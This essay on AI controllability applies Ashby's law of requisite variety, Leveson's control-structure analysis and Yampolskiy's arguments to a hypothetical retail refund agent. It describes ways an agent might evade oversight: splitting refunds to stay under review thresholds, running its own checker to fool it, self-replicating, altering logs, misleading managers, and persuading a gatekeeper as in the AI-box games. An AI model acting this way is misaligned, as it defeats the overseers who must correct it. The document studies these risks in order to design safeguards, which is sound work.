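Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, and that nobody has shown that controlling it is possible even in principle. One of his arguments uses a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to a gym, because it has decided that exercise would be good for them. Yampolskiy concludes that people can have control or safety, but not both.

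The trade-off is real, but the example doesn't show that every compromise is unacceptable. A car that is told to stop and pulls over at the first safe place has followed the order, and the passenger can still give another. Yampolskiy also counts malicious orders from people as part of the control problem, although obeying them makes a deployment unsafe rather than uncontrollable.

Yampolskiy focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to the hardest problem would also solve the easier ones. But even if nobody can control a superintelligence, it may still be possible to control a refund agent. Yampolskiy accepts that a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable, and leaves the cases in between for later work.

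His standard is also stricter than an engineer's, because he argues that partial safety isn't enough when humanity's existence is at risk. That is a serious argument if a single failure could be final, but he is choosing a threshold, not reporting a discovery about AI. A delivery company doesn't fully control its drivers, and Chin and colleagues argue that nobody has absolute control of anything, because no goal is certain to be achieved and no system can counter every disturbance.

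Baumann, one of several opponents Yampolskiy quotes, argues that designers are free to choose an AI's internal structure, its goals and how it interacts with the world. He puts the chance of successful alignment at about 80% after allowing for other people's views. Developers have less freedom than this suggests, because they train a language model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. A retailer has the most freedom in choosing how the AI interacts with the world, because it can decide which tools to connect.

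### Can a less capable overseer control a more capable agent?

Ashby's law of requisite variety, which concerns a controller's capacity to counter disturbances, gives a more general reason for doubt. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) explains the law with a game. An opponent chooses a row of this table, and the regulator sees the choice and picks a column. The regulator wants the outcome to be *a*.

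| Opponent's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The regulator can always win, by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If it loses column γ, it can no longer get a when the opponent plays 3. If it has only one column, the opponent decides the outcome. As long as no outcome appears twice in a column,

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

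Taking logarithms gives V_O ≥ V_D − V_R, where V is variety. Suppose the refund agent meets 1,000 kinds of complaint, each needing different handling, and the overseer has only ten instructions. At least 100 different outcomes will result, although the retailer wants only one, a correct decision. More instructions may not help. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and an overseer who always clicks "approve" has in effect only one response.

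Ashby wrote that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". By the same reasoning, one overseer can't regulate in detail what a fleet of faster agents does.

But the formula assumes that each response works differently against each disturbance. Ashby contrasts a fencer, who has to parry every thrust, with a tortoise, whose shell stops many kinds of blow without any reaction. If one response can turn k disturbances into the same outcome, the minimum number of outcomes is

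number of disturbances / (k × number of responses)

*The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this effect buffering. Suppose fraudsters know 1,000 ways to make the agent attempt a £2,000 refund. The payment software can block them all with one response, rejection, so k is 1,000 and the minimum is one outcome. Locks work the same way, since one lock can stop many methods of breaking in.

A less capable overseer can therefore keep an agent within limits, but may not be able to correct its individual decisions. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who moves a flock with a dog but doesn't control each sheep. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reports a similar division of labour in practitioners' writing about AI agents, in which machines handle the variety of situations while people set boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences.

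A limit blocks only the route it covers, and a more capable agent is more likely to find another, such as persuading whoever can lift the limit. Fox describes five games in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper, by text alone, to release it. He succeeded in three. Five games are too few to establish a success rate, but they are a reason not to let the overseer raise the £200 limit during a conversation. The retailer could require two people to approve any increase and a day's wait before it takes effect.

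Ashby's law also applies to the certifier's own work. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a single audit can't be the only oversight of a fleet of agents, because the audit happens once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper calls this an application of the law, not a proof. A certifier can respond by approving limits that keep operating after the audit.

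### Machines that engineers did not understand

Engineers trust tests of aircraft partly because equations connect one test with another. If an aeroplane flies well at 150 and 170 knots, they can usually predict how it will fly at 160, because lift changes smoothly with speed. By contrast, an agent may correctly handle "the vase arrived broken" and "the vase came in pieces" but fail on a third wording. The agent's developer knows every number in the model, a more exact description than anyone has of a wing, but can't use those numbers to predict the agent's next decision reliably.

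This matters because, as Chin and colleagues interpret a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, whoever decides how to intervene needs a good model of what they are controlling. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that nobody has an exact rule for how an agent's surroundings will respond, either.

Engineers and doctors have often controlled things they couldn't fully describe. James Watt fitted governors to steam engines in 1788, but James Clerk Maxwell didn't publish a mathematical analysis of governors until 1868. Anaesthetists have put patients to sleep since the 1840s without a complete theory of how the drugs work. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) argues that people can learn enough to control a system by systematically probing its inputs and outputs.

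These precedents are encouraging but limited. Steam power developed alongside fatal boiler explosions, including one that destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865 and killed more than 1,000 people. Anaesthetists can work without a complete theory because a larger dose generally has a stronger effect, patients respond in broadly similar ways, and someone watches each patient throughout. A refund agent has no equivalent of a dose. Testing it from outside may also miss what doesn't show in its replies. Kalman proved that this can happen in linear systems.

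Run-time assurance partly avoids the problem, because it requires a trusted model of the safeguards, not of the agent.

### When the system models its controller

An AI agent can learn how its overseers work and may change its behaviour accordingly, unlike the gusts of wind that a pilot has to correct for.

Melo and colleagues describe an extreme case. Suppose someone writes a checker that declares any AI program safe or unsafe. An adversary could then write a program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the program's own code. The program misbehaves if the verdict is "safe" and behaves well if it is "unsafe", so the checker is wrong either way.

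The trick works only if the agent can finish running the checker before it has to act, so it fails if the checker takes an hour and the agent has a minute. Melo and colleagues object that a computer powerful enough to check another would need a still more powerful one to check it, and so on without end. This regress is a problem for a checker that must predict everything an agent might do, but much less of one for payment software simple enough for a person to check.

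In everyday use, an agent that has read in staff emails that only refunds above £150 are reviewed could split a £190 refund into two of £95 to avoid review. A model that can tell when it is being evaluated has another opportunity to adapt, and the shutdown theorems describe goals that could give it a reason to do so. Ashby recognised that regulation becomes a subject for game theory when each side responds to the other's moves, as in chess.

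Security engineering is more useful here than aviation because its methods assume an intelligent opponent. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. The retailer could apply the same principle by reviewing a random 10% of refunds of every size. Even if the agent knew the rule, it couldn't know which refunds staff would check. If it made 30 wrong refunds, the chance that all of them would go undetected is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, assuming reviewers recognise every wrong refund they check.

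### Open surroundings and copies that spread

An aircraft operates in many combinations of wind, weight and temperature, but they come from a fairly short list of conditions. An agent that reads email can receive any text a person or another program can write.

A system can be controllable even when the number of possible situations is very large. Ashby considers a heated water bath that may be cooled by a draught, warmed by sunshine or disturbed by a cold object. A series of 400 such events has 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹⁹¹, yet a regulator with one correct response to each of the three disturbances can handle them all. He concludes that discovering a constraint of this kind can make an impossible task of regulation possible. If nearly all complaints fall into 20 kinds, the retailer can test those 20 and send anything unfamiliar to staff. Recognising the unfamiliar ones is difficult,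 however, because a fraudster will try to make a new trick look like an ordinary complaint.

A sharper difference is that an AI agent with enough access might start copies of itself on computers its overseer can't see, whereas a faulty aeroplane can't make another aeroplane. If the number of copies doubles every hour, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten hours. If responders shut down a share s of the copies after each doubling, the number changes by a factor of 2(1 − s) an hour, so it keeps growing unless they shut down at least half of the copies every hour.

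Nuclear reactor operators manage the same kind of growth by keeping it slow enough to control. A retailer can do something similar by blocking the agent from creating accounts, renting computers or starting other agents. Neutrons don't look for ways around a reactor's controls, so the comparison weakens if the agent looks for ways around these restrictions.

People can spread copies too. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that anyone who obtains a verified safe AI program could remove its safeguards and distribute the altered version, with no way to recall it. This is a strong argument against trying to guarantee that every AI system will stay safe. A certificate for one deployment doesn't cover other systems or altered copies. But if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, the retailer's stop switch won't affect copies that other people run.

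### Leveson's control structure

In the 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*, MIT safety researcher Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. This view offers a way to compare agents with machines without treating the agent as a machine part. Accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software treated this as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but nobody had allowed for how they would interact.

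Leveson's method looks for ways a control action can cause harm. Applied to the refund agent's stop order, it gives four questions, none of which requires equations describing the agent. What happens if nobody gives the order when it is needed? What if someone gives it when stopping does harm, such as halfway through a payment? What if it comes too late or in the wrong sequence? What if it ends too soon because other software automatically restores the agent's credentials?

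*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after Leveson's book, applies her approach to AI loss of control. It arranges the controllers in levels, with the agent at the bottom, then the teams that develop and monitor it, then the company's leaders, and finally regulators, courts and the public. At each level, the analyst asks whether the controller can sense what is happening, understand it, decide well and act. For example, false logs would damage a company's ability to sense a problem, and lobbying could damage a regulator's ability to decide well.

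The essay also notes that AI is unusual because an agent can act on any level of the structure meant to control it, whereas an aeroplane can't act on the authority that certifies it. An agent could alter its logs, mislead a manager or produce propaganda that influences voters. Even without bad intent, automating research would leave fewer people inside a company who might notice a problem and report it.

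Under Leveson's approach, engineers' methods for setting limits, checking feedback and looking for missing control actions still apply to AI. But a certifier can't treat controllability as a fixed property of the agent, like the strength of a wing, and has to ask whether the agent could influence its overseers or the company behind them. The certifier is also part of the control structure if an AI system drafts the reports they read.

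The approach can reveal a missing safeguard, but it doesn't measure how safe the whole structure is. According to the essay, choosing which systems to examine takes judgement, so two analysts could examine the same retailer and reach different conclusions. A certifier would still need overseer trials, response times and tests of the stop switch to decide whether each part works well enough.

### What is easier with software

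In several ways, agents are easier to test than any aircraft. A manufacturer can afford to build only a few test aeroplanes, but a tester can run 1,000 copies of an agent at once. If each copy handled 40 complaints a minute, together they would handle 3 million in 75 minutes, which would take 27 years in ordinary business. The main difficulty is finding 3 million complaints that are realistic and sufficiently different from one another.

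A tester can also replay an event. Suppose the refund agent pays a fraudster after reading a forged notice. If the software saved everything the agent had read and written, the tester can run 1,000 copies of the agent from the moment before the payment. If 30 of them pay, the chance of a wrong payment from that point is about 3%. The tester can then remove the notice, change only its wording or restore a missing rule, and see how the figure changes. Air crash investigators can reconstruct a flight in a simulator, but they can't return the crew to the state of mind they were in before the crash.

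Resetting an agent also avoids a limit on overseer trials, in which each person can provide only one clean result. A tester can erase the agent's record of the first test and run a second under the same conditions, though the agent may still recognise that the second is a test.

A tester can pause an agent between steps and examine its records or, with the developer's help, its internal activity, but nobody can pause an aeroplane in mid-air to inspect a wing. Dangerous tests are also safer to run on an agent and easier to repeat. If an agent empties a simulated bank account, the tester restores the account and starts again, whereas a test pilot who loses control may die.

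These advantages depend on access to the model. A retailer that uses a model through its developer's service can save the agent's records, but it can't replay an old incident after the developer withdraws the version involved. The outside world is harder to restore than the agent, since a simulated customer may not reply as the real one did. A new fault can also reach every copy of an agent within minutes, just as a correction can.

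The advantages also don't extend to the people in the deployment. A tester can run 1,000 copies of the refund agent this afternoon, but can't copy its overseer. To find out whether 29 overseers would notice a fraud during an ordinary shift, the certifier has to find 29 people and wait for their shifts.
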